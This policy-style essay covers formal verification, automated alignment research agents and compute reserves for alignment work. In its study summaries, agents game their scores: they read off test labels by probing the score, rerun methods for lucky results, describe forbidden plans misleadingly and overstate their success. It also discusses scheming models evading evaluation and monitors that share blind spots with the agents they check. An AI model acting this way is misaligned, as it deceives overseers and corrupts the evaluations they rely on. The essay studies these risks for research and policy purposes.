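Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the physical world. Engineers verified software for the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof covered only the program's internal logic. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave roughly 80% of it.

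Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the some 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, made a similar point in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the framework mostly shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality.

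Ammann's main reply is that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, it could reliably predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. For viruses, she proposes checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells, and refusing to make anything that might get into a cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies.

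Such caution can make certification impossible. If the world model for the water tank allows rain to add 3 metres an hour, no certificate exists for the same controller, because two bad hours could raise the level from 6 metres to 9.75. The owner would need a bigger tank or a better controller. In a complicated setting, a model broad enough to be reliable may allow so many disasters that no useful system can be certified.

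Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan a catastrophe reliably, accurate world models must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to limit the results of every plan. Yu (2026) concludes from a survey of learned world models, *Towards Safe World Models*, that good prediction is not enough, since errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

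In a comment on Ammann's replies, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. That request is reasonable, and the work of ARIA's red team should provide part of a demonstration for software, but it won't show whether the method works for people, economies or diseases. Hatfield-Dodds also supported monitoring systems while they run, but thought a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. This objection is less persuasive, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and the monitor checks whether they still hold.

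### Verified software and aligned models

Even a perfect proof about a piece of software does not establish the aims of the AI that wrote the software. Hatfield-Dodds thinks verification tools are far from able to handle the weights of models with even a few billion parameters. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise found that existing methods could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

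Ammann describes guaranteed safe AI as a way to contain a powerful system while getting useful work from it, and says it does not try to change the system's goals. One reader asked what share of economically valuable work could be done within such limits. Nobody has a good estimate, and companies already sell general agents that work without a gatekeeper.

A very large budget could therefore be a good investment in cybersecurity without doing much for alignment. ARIA estimates that solving the software part of cyber defence could be worth £1 trillion a year or more worldwide. That figure is speculative, but even a small fraction of it would justify a programme costing billions. At about £3 million a team, £1 billion would pay for about 330 blue teams, or roughly 700 to 1,300 people. Verification specialists are scarce, so a funder would probably have to expand gradually and rely heavily on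 AI.

Alignment research would benefit most directly from safer places to run experiments. Verified barriers between an agent and outside computers might have helped against July's attack on Hugging Face, though not necessarily against Anthropic's four incidents, which began with a configuration mistake. ARIA explicitly leaves misconfiguration out of its claim that proofs can give defenders the advantage. A specification for a secure test environment would have to cover the settings as well as the code. A few blue teams could attempt one for about £10 million.

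## Automated alignment research

AI agents that search for proofs can also search for better ways to train AI models. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes alignment methods, runs the experiments and reads the results. If AARs work well, a funder can rent a thousand agents for a week instead of waiting years for universities to train more researchers.

How much an agent can take over depends on the kind of work. Coding is the easiest to hand over because the researcher decides what to test and the agent only writes and runs the program. Agents can also search for solutions to outcome-gradable problems, where a computer can score each attempt automatically. The researcher supplies the problem and the scoring method, and the agents decide what to try. Choosing the problem is much harder to automate because there is no score for a new question.

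The case of the agent that deleted a failing check involves all three kinds of work. An AAR could write a program that counts deleted checks, or search for training that reduces the count. Someone also has to decide whether deleting checks is the behaviour most worth worrying about.

AI companies already use AI for much of their coding. OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol for tasks ranging from debugging training systems to running experiments, according to the trade publication The Decoder. It also reports Anthropic's estimate that people make a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. But *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well agents judge experiments, cites a METR assessment of four frontier companies that found no evidence of agents setting research agendas or budgets. Both could be true if most directional decisions are small, such as which setting to try next.

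### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may soon have to supervise models that are more capable than they are. Weak-to-strong supervision lets researchers study this problem while they can still check the answers, by using a small model in place of the human supervisor.

1. Researchers train a small model, the teacher, to do a task such as predicting which of two answers people prefer.
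2. The teacher labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
3. Researchers train a larger model, the student, using the teacher's labels but not the true ones.
4. For comparison, they train a copy of the student on the true labels.

A student model can outperform the teacher that labels its training data because it already learned a great deal from pretraining on text. If the teacher's mistakes are scattered, the simplest rule that fits most of the labels is usually the right one. But the student may also learn the mistakes if they follow a pattern.

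The usual measure of success is performance gap recovered:

PGR = (S − T) / (C − T)

Here S is the student's accuracy, T is the teacher's, and C is the accuracy of the copy trained on the true labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the copy 80% and the student 75%, PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes didn't lower the student's accuracy.

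### Nine agents and $18,000

In April 2026, Anthropic published a test of AARs on this problem, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues). The test used a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with four billion. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's collections of human judgements. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

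They then gave the problem to nine AARs built on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in an isolated environment but could post findings to a shared forum and download the others' code. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

Some of their methods were fairly intuitive. One estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, corrected the labels accordingly and reached a PGR of 0.78. Wen and colleagues considered another method alien. It mainly checked whether the labels matched the way the student already grouped the examples internally, and training on the half that matched best gave a PGR of 0.75.

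The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 probably exaggerates the agents' advantage. The two people were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

The team also did much better when each agent started from a different broad direction. Without this, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions, so a thousand agents may explore far fewer than a thousand ideas.

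### Uneven transfer and gaming of the score

Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on new tasks, changing only their settings. The best one also worked for judging mathematics and code. The other worked for mathematics but failed for code because it relied on the student's initial predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out Sonnet's existing knowledge. They may be right, but there is no evidence yet that the agents' discoveries help a model of commercial size.

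The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem.

- In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so they could ignore the teacher.
- In coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked.
- They trained the same model with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- They changed one prediction at a time and watched the score, which revealed the true label.

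Inferring test answers from changes in the score is hard to block. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, changing one answer moves accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and the direction reveals the right answer. Limiting submissions stopped this kind of gaming only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Wen and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from having ideas and testing them to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without gaming.

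### Ten alignment failures

In the next Anthropic study, from August 2026, Chen and colleagues put much more effort into the evaluations. They picked ten known failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's rules), obeying instructions hidden in documents, seeking power, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. They had AARs built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train these failures out of open models with two to seven billion weights.

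1. Four other agents survey the literature and write a shared summary of earlier methods.
2. Five AARs work on one failure at the same time. Each chooses a method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Monitoring models read the paper and the code. They reject any method that uses test data, copies answers from a stronger model or differs from its description.
4. The AAR trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
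5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks, checks that it has kept its general abilities and posts the result.
6. The AARs read one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the program works out how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the new model has closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

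It then combines the benchmark scores using the geometric mean. If a method closes 90%, 30% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 30%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall, so agents gain little by specialising in a single benchmark.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the AARs had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and appeared in almost all the Petri audits.

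This success depended on having several benchmarks. When a team of AARs worked on obeying hidden instructions with only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there but only 2.0% on a second benchmark, and it made the model worse on a third. The agents had learned to beat a particular test. Three larger experiments on jailbreaks, each with eight AARs and a single benchmark, had similar results.

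The check on general abilities was also rather weak, because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow detailed instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single drop was large enough to fail the check, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten.

### A comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and received 30, covering seven of the failures. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea, which the team then implemented. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

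The comparison heavily favours the AARs, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, so they could not improve them, while the AARs' score was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. A fairer test would also give people 150 attempts, but hardly anyone could afford it, because the researchers cost $150 an hour, compared with about $4 in model fees for the agents.

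Starting the agents from human ideas did not help either. Teams that began with one researcher's idea did about as well as teams that chose their own, and so did teams whose five agents each began with a different idea. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. The lack of benefit is a little surprising after Wen and colleagues' result, but these AARs had also read a literature survey, which may have given them enough good starting points.

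Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others copied the format of a benchmark into their training data, or described a forbidden plan in misleading terms. None of the cheats became a winning method. The true rate could be higher, because the count includes only what the monitor noticed. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed each case and also powered the AARs, so the checker and the agents may share blind spots.

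More searching eventually stopped helping. In one of the largest runs, twelve AARs, each with eight chips, worked for a week on a model with 72 billion weights. They found their best method 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. At $3 per chip-hour, those last 80 hours would have cost about $23,000.

### Sonnet 5 trains an early version of Opus 4.8

In these experiments a strong model improved much weaker ones. For future models, developers would need a weaker model to align a stronger one, so Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some alignment training, but lacked most of what Anthropic gives a model before release.

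Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best contained only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The score came from Petri audits covering all ten failures. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model refuse more harmless requests or recognise more tests.

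This is the study's most encouraging result, but Sonnet 5 chose its data using the same audit that produced the 65%. The released model had to satisfy many other demands, and nobody has reported how the two compare on an audit that wasn't used in the search. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### Taste in experiments

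The Anthropic studies measure how well agents search once somebody has set the problem. Research taste is the ability to choose worthwhile problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two of these skills on eight unpublished AI research tasks, one of which was making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test described the experiments it wanted, and a separate coding agent ran them. The human standard for each task was the best attempt from a pool of 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent.

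Their main measure compares how long the experiments have to run:

compute multiplier = expert's chip-hours / model's chip-hours to reach the same score

If an expert needs 40 hours on a chip and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

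The advantage shrank when models had no score to guide them. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, and the multiplier of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never tried this harder version. Still, most alignment research resembles it, because researchers usually have to invent their own measure of progress.

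Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 model submissions contained a component that was new to the literature. The human submissions didn't either, so the tasks may not have needed one.

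In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested invention more directly. They asked agents to discover a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the human method, but they had a score to improve and thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their success in their reports. The test covered only one method, but it suggests that a clear score is not enough for agents to solve a problem that needs a new idea.

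### Open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resembles what a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using AI models and a separate budget for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

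The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the choice of experiments "bizarre", and the other objected that the agent had tried a few signals, failed, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

More money would not have helped, since both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again.

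A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. The sample is still very small. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

Agents have not yet shown that they can choose good alignment problems either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and other researchers would agree about 77% of the time. The 77% applies only to cases where the researchers were confident after discussion and one proposal had clearly beaten the other. Before discussion and without this selection, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time.

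That low figure makes it unclear whose judgement an agent should learn when it is trained to choose problems. Other studies of early-stage judgement are no more encouraging. In *rTaste*, teams of agents did not propose measurably better experiments than a single agent. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that chose its own questions and wrote five papers, but AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low.

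### How automated research could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. In their scenario, today's agents and human researchers study how to align the next model and then estimate how likely it is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden aim. If the risk looks low enough, the developer releases the model, which then helps to study its successor. People do less of the work with each generation.

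Their argument has four main premises.

1. **Researchers can measure only proxies.** Somebody has to judge what honesty tests, model organisms and signals inside a model imply about its behaviour after release. Seemingly crisp tasks also contain such judgements. An agent that attacks a model to find its flaws must decide which behaviours to look for and what counts as finding one.

2. **The evidence is correlated.** Studies by agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to be wrong together. Suppose there is initially an even chance that a model is scheming, and each of ten papers reports a result three times as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about one in 59,000. If all ten rely on an assumption that still has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and they are uninformative if it is, the risk is about 5%, or roughly 3,000 times as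 high.

3. **Reviewers will miss errors.** Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might, for example, name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is in a test. They can also produce far more research than people have time to read, and some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for anyone to follow.

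4. **Feedback may come too late.** The experiment that exposes an error could be the release of a dangerous model.

Bowkis and colleagues take the fourth premise from Charlie Griffin, who also contributed to their paper. It concerns tasks that are unsafe to verify, as distinct from hard to verify. For example, it would be easy to see whether a model seized control of a data centre, but the only way to find out whether it would is to give it the opportunity.

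If the premises are right, researchers could conclude in good faith that a dangerous model is safe. More human feedback would not solve this. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, neither of which is ready. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to harder judgements. Or they could use scalable oversight to break those judgements into easier ones.

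### Leike and Carlsmith

Jan Leike, who worked on the Anthropic weak-to-strong study, has advocated automating alignment research for years. One of his main arguments is that people can usually judge research much more easily than they can produce it. Wen and colleagues report that their AARs' methods took far less time to understand and verify than to invent. They also argue that handing well-specified problems to AARs leaves people more time for the vague ones.

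Some researchers doubt that agents need good research taste, since a large enough variety of attempts may find the best method without it. This is persuasive when a computer can score the attempts. Otherwise, somebody still needs taste to recognise the good attempt among a thousand.

Wen and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people train agents on problems that nobody can score. This would answer Bowkis and colleagues, because flawed human judgement would then be good enough to train the agents. But a small model's mistakes may be easier to correct than those nearly all experts share. Even the method that recovered 78% of the gap on a four-billion-weight student model produced no clear gain on Sonnet 4.

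The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more cautious case in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He accepts that conceptual work is hard to evaluate, but thinks much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people can check reasonably well. He suggests developers could automate that part first and use it to learn how training generalises and how to supervise the rest. Bowkis and colleagues agree that a good theory of generalisation would help, but doubt that experiments are as easy to check as they look, since someone must still judge what the results mean for a more powerful model.

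### How the experiments bear on the argument

The two Anthropic studies are most informative about proxies. Optimising a single benchmark usually produced methods that worked only on that benchmark, as Bowkis and colleagues would expect, but optimising several at once improved results on tests the agents had not seen. So a varied set of proxies can be much better than one, at least for failures that people already know how to measure. All of these tests, including the unseen ones, are still proxies for how a model behaves after release.

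Some evidence suggests that the agents' work is correlated. In both studies the agents tended to settle on a few approaches, and in Chen and colleagues' study 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy came from one family. This did little damage because a score showed whether the methods worked. Neither study had agents combine many uncertain findings into an estimate of risk, the task where correlation would matter most.

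The evidence on missed errors is harder to interpret. Researchers failed to predict the AARs' tricks but recognised them afterwards. The faults in Kirgis and colleagues' papers were obvious to specialists. These cases show that agents make many mistakes and people catch plenty of them, but an experiment cannot count errors that nobody found. The experiments provide no evidence on safe feedback because all the models were safe enough to test.

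There is therefore a strong case for funding AARs where their results can be scored reliably. At $18,000 a search, $100 million would pay for about 5,500 searches like the one on weak-to-strong supervision. Nobody has 5,500 important alignment problems with scores that agents can't game, and Chen and colleagues needed three to five benchmarks for each of their ten problems. A large programme would have to spend heavily on evaluations before it could use that many agents.

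It could also test the premise about missed errors fairly cheaply. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team have an agent plant errors in a collection of research papers and another team try to find them with AI help. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, it would cost $360,000 to have three specialists each spend eight hours on each of 100 papers. As with model organisms, planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. But if specialists missed most of the planted errors, it would be reckless to let a developer release a model based on thousands of automated papers.

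## Reserving national computing power for alignment research

Automated alignment researchers (AARs) and the models they experiment on both need computing power, or compute. A compute reservation sets compute aside for a stated purpose before anyone knows exactly which projects will use it. It would give alignment researchers priority over other users, even those willing to pay more.

A reservation could take four forms, which differ mainly in how large a model researchers can train and whether they can inspect the weights of frontier models.

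| Form | Training large models | Inspecting frontier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an AI company's chips | Yes, up to frontier size | Yes, but usually only for the company's own staff |
| Time on a public supercomputer | Medium-sized models, and further training of open ones | No, only the weights of open models |
| Credits for commercial models | Only the further training that the developer sells | No |
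| Dedicated secure cluster | Yes, if the cluster is big enough | Yes, if developers hand over the weights |

Credits are enough for an AAR that experiments on a small open model, because it only has to send requests to the commercial model it runs on, but they don't let researchers read the commercial model's activations. OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that requires frontier models and a lot of compute.

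A secure cluster like the one the Federation of American Scientists proposed could give outsiders that access, as could the government facilities in the Foundation for American Innovation's plan. But a government that buys the chips still needs either the developer's agreement or a law to get the right to a model's weights.

### What a billion dollars would buy

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with AARs cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 45 million agent-hours, enough to run 5,200 agents day and night for a year. It would pay for about 55,000 experiments of the same size. If researchers had ten problems that a computer could grade reliably, and ran twenty such experiments on each, they would spend $3.6 million and leave about $996 million unspent.

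Anthropic's August study gives a figure of about $4 an hour, which is four fifths lower than the figure from four months earlier but not directly comparable with it. The $4 covers only fees for the model that powers the agents, not the chips on which they trained other models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the earlier study's $18,000 as the compute for the whole project. The two studies also used different models and set different problems.

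Each attempt in the August study trained a small model for half an hour on one chip. The same training would take about 143 times as long on a model with a trillion weights as on one with seven billion. That comes to 71 chip-hours, which is still cheap at $214, assuming $3 an hour. Attempts become expensive if each one has to repeat a frontier model's post-training, at an assumed $1–10 million a run.

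Long agent tasks are expensive for another reason, which is that each test takes so long. Suppose researchers want to know whether a training method stops agents from cheating on two-day jobs. Testing each version of the agent on 100 such jobs, at $4 an hour in model fees, would cost $19,200. The table adds the cost of 150 attempts to the original $18,000, because the AARs made about that many attempts per problem in August.

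| Experiment in each attempt | Added cost per attempt | Cost of a campaign | Campaigns for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, as in April 2026 | none | $18,000 | about 55,000 |
| Short training run on a trillion-weight model | $214 | about $50,000 | about 20,000 |
| 100 agent tasks of 48 hours each | $19,200 | about $2.9 million | about 345 |
| Full post-training of a frontier model | $1–10 million | $150 million to $1.5 billion | six at most |

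Long tasks also slow the search. If each method took two days to score, five AARs working in parallel would need 60 days to try 150 methods. A funder could run all 150 at once, but then no agent could learn from another's results.

Training a frontier model from scratch costs even more. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. On chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, a run of 10²⁶ would take 69 million chip-hours and cost about $208 million, so $1 billion would pay for four such runs. Few alignment projects need to train a model from scratch, but one that does is testing whether changing the text used in the first stage of training makes a model more honest.

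A billion dollars also buys little compute by AI companies' standards. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. That is about a billion dollars every nine days.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

The best-known attempt to reserve computing power for alignment failed. In *Introducing Superalignment*, published in July 2023, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" over four years to aligning AI much smarter than people. A new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. Anthropic's experiments have since begun to test a later version of this plan.

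OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year later. According to half a dozen people familiar with its work, the team never received anything close to the promised share (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, they routinely refused the team's requests for more. A later New Yorker investigation, cited by Tech Brew, put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

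One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the 20% meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth. The first reading would amount to four times as much as the second, and under the third nobody could have shown before 2026 that OpenAI had broken the commitment. OpenAI later said that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, and that it was still keeping it. The announcement gives some support to the company-wide reading, since OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute, though it also called the new team its "chief basic research bet".

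The pledge would also have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's compute. It applied to compute secured by July 2023, and Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute has tripled every year. If its compute grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of what the company had three years later.

The team still published work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weak model to control a stronger one. Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas, though it is impossible to know what those would have produced. The sources also said that when Sutskever left, the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. The episode is good evidence that a company's promise needs an exact definition and someone with the power to enforce it.

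### What Anthropic has published

In September 2026, Anthropic went further than OpenAI had in 2023 by publishing how it actually used its chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among three measures that the company thinks the public should see. During the week of July 13–20, safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research led by AI agents used about 12%.

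The 6% is a share of Anthropic's research compute, not its total compute. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third went on serving customers. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one frontier lab's accounts, which show at least 73% going to uses other than serving paying customers. If 73% of Anthropic's bill was for research and July's 6% share was typical, safety work used about $390 million of compute in six months. A public reserve of $1 billion spread over five years would provide about a quarter as much per year, so its main value would be to let people outside the company do the research.

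A week is a short sample, and Anthropic decided for itself what counted as safety. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company also argues the share understates its effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. This is plausible, since a linear probe takes almost no compute to train, and a team that finds a good one has done no less safety research than a team that uses a whole data centre. If so, a large reserved share could be a poor target, because people can meet it by running wasteful experiments. Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues asked in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A share of the budget is a better measure of effort, because a budget can pay for people as well as chips.

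### Public supercomputers

Britain has public computers that it could reserve for alignment research, but it has not clearly done so. The government announced £300 million for the first phase of its AI Research Resource on the opening day of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, according to *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, from the national research funder UKRI. Most of the later calls for projects have had priorities other than safety.

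- The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited work on fundamental AI research, biology, materials, and defence and national security. An alignment project might have qualified under the first heading.
- Startup Networks' *AIRR compute opportunity* describes a call for AI in science, with subjects such as nuclear fusion and medicine. Projects could ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours.
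- Companies backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can receive up to a million chip-hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.
- A quicker route offers 10,000 chip-hours, which UKRI requires researchers to use within three months. It comes with no money for salaries.

The UK AI Security Institute uses the same supercomputer, Isambard-AI, for safety experiments, according to AI Tech Connect, a little-known website. The site does not give the size of any reserved share.

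Isambard-AI has 5,444 chips, which could supply about 48 million chip-hours a year if they ran continuously. A tenth of that would be worth about $14 million a year at $3 per chip-hour and could support three projects of the largest size. This would be plenty for building model organisms from open models or running small-model AARs, but not for training a frontier model, since a run of 10²⁶ calculations would occupy the entire machine for about 17 months.

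The *UK Compute Roadmap* says the government plans to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. A tenth of the computing time on a machine twenty times the size of Isambard-AI would be worth about $290 million a year at today's prices. Britain could therefore create a very large alignment reserve without a new budget by setting aside a share in the rules before other users come to depend on the time.

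The United States and the EU also have shared machines. According to Government Technology, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to offer computing, data and training to students and AI researchers. The EU's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, serves science and industry in general. Alignment researchers can apply to such programmes, but they compete with all other applicants.

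The White House's *National Strategic Computing Reserve Blueprint* (2021) is an American precedent for reserving computing power in advance. It proposed a reserve of machines from several sectors that the government could activate quickly in a national crisis. The proposal was based on the consortium that gave researchers supercomputer time during the COVID-19 pandemic. Such a reserve consists mostly of agreements, so chips don't have to sit idle until an emergency.

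### Should a government reserve compute before it is needed?

One argument for a reserve is that chips could be scarce when alignment researchers urgently need them. If a company discovered that its newest model had been sabotaging safety tests, dozens of teams would want chips at once to find out why and check other models, while companies would want the same chips for customers. In May, Epoch AI's overview page *AI scaling* reported that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

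Organizations outside the frontier labs are not yet short of chips in general. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, but the top companies may take a much larger share within a few years, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The best time to negotiate priority for alignment research is before then, while other companies still have compute to sell.

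Against this, an idle reserve is very expensive. Ten thousand chips that stand unused for a year waste about $260 million at $3 an hour. Let p be the chance that researchers will need the reserve in a given year, k the multiple of the normal price they would otherwise pay in a crisis, and r the share of the cost that lending out the chips recovers in a quiet year. Reserving is cheaper than waiting if

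p·k > 1 − (1 − p)·r

Assuming a one-in-ten chance of a crisis, a reserve that is never lent out saves money only if crisis prices are more than ten times normal. If lending recovers 80% of the cost, the threshold falls to 2.8 times. The formula leaves out the possibility that nobody will sell chips at any price, which is the best reason to reserve some anyway.

Hardware also ages quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a cluster as large as today's largest would be less than a tenth of the record size in two years. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. A funder who bought everything in advance would miss a large improvement.

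Gan still argues for spending early. In his model, an AI company starts with 50% of its compute on making models more capable, 5% on safety and 45% on customers, and takes 18 months to go from an automated programmer to AI that outperforms top experts. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later model, so knowledge gained earlier helps for longer. Moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of services at the period's average level.

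These results depend on the uncertain assumption that more safety compute reliably produces more safety knowledge. The model is more useful for comparing possible sources of chips. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of the compute used, so cutting capability research from 50% of the total to 40% slows it by only about 11%. Gan finds that a company loses less by taking chips from capability research than from customers when research uses more than about 64% of its compute, as it apparently does at Anthropic.

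A reserve might also make AI more capable. Better ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher could help companies build stronger products, and nobody can tell from the chips whether an experiment is meant for alignment or for products. Gan found that committing to a fixed share before knowing how well safety research works has little downside, unless the research also advances capabilities.

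### Rules for sharing out a reserve

OpenAI's pledge was vague about amounts, so a reserve should guarantee a minimum number of chip-hours every quarter and specify the generation of chip. A company could instead promise a share of its current compute, so that the reserve grows with the company. Either way, unused hours should not return to the general pool at the end of a quarter, because that would give managers a reason to delay approvals.

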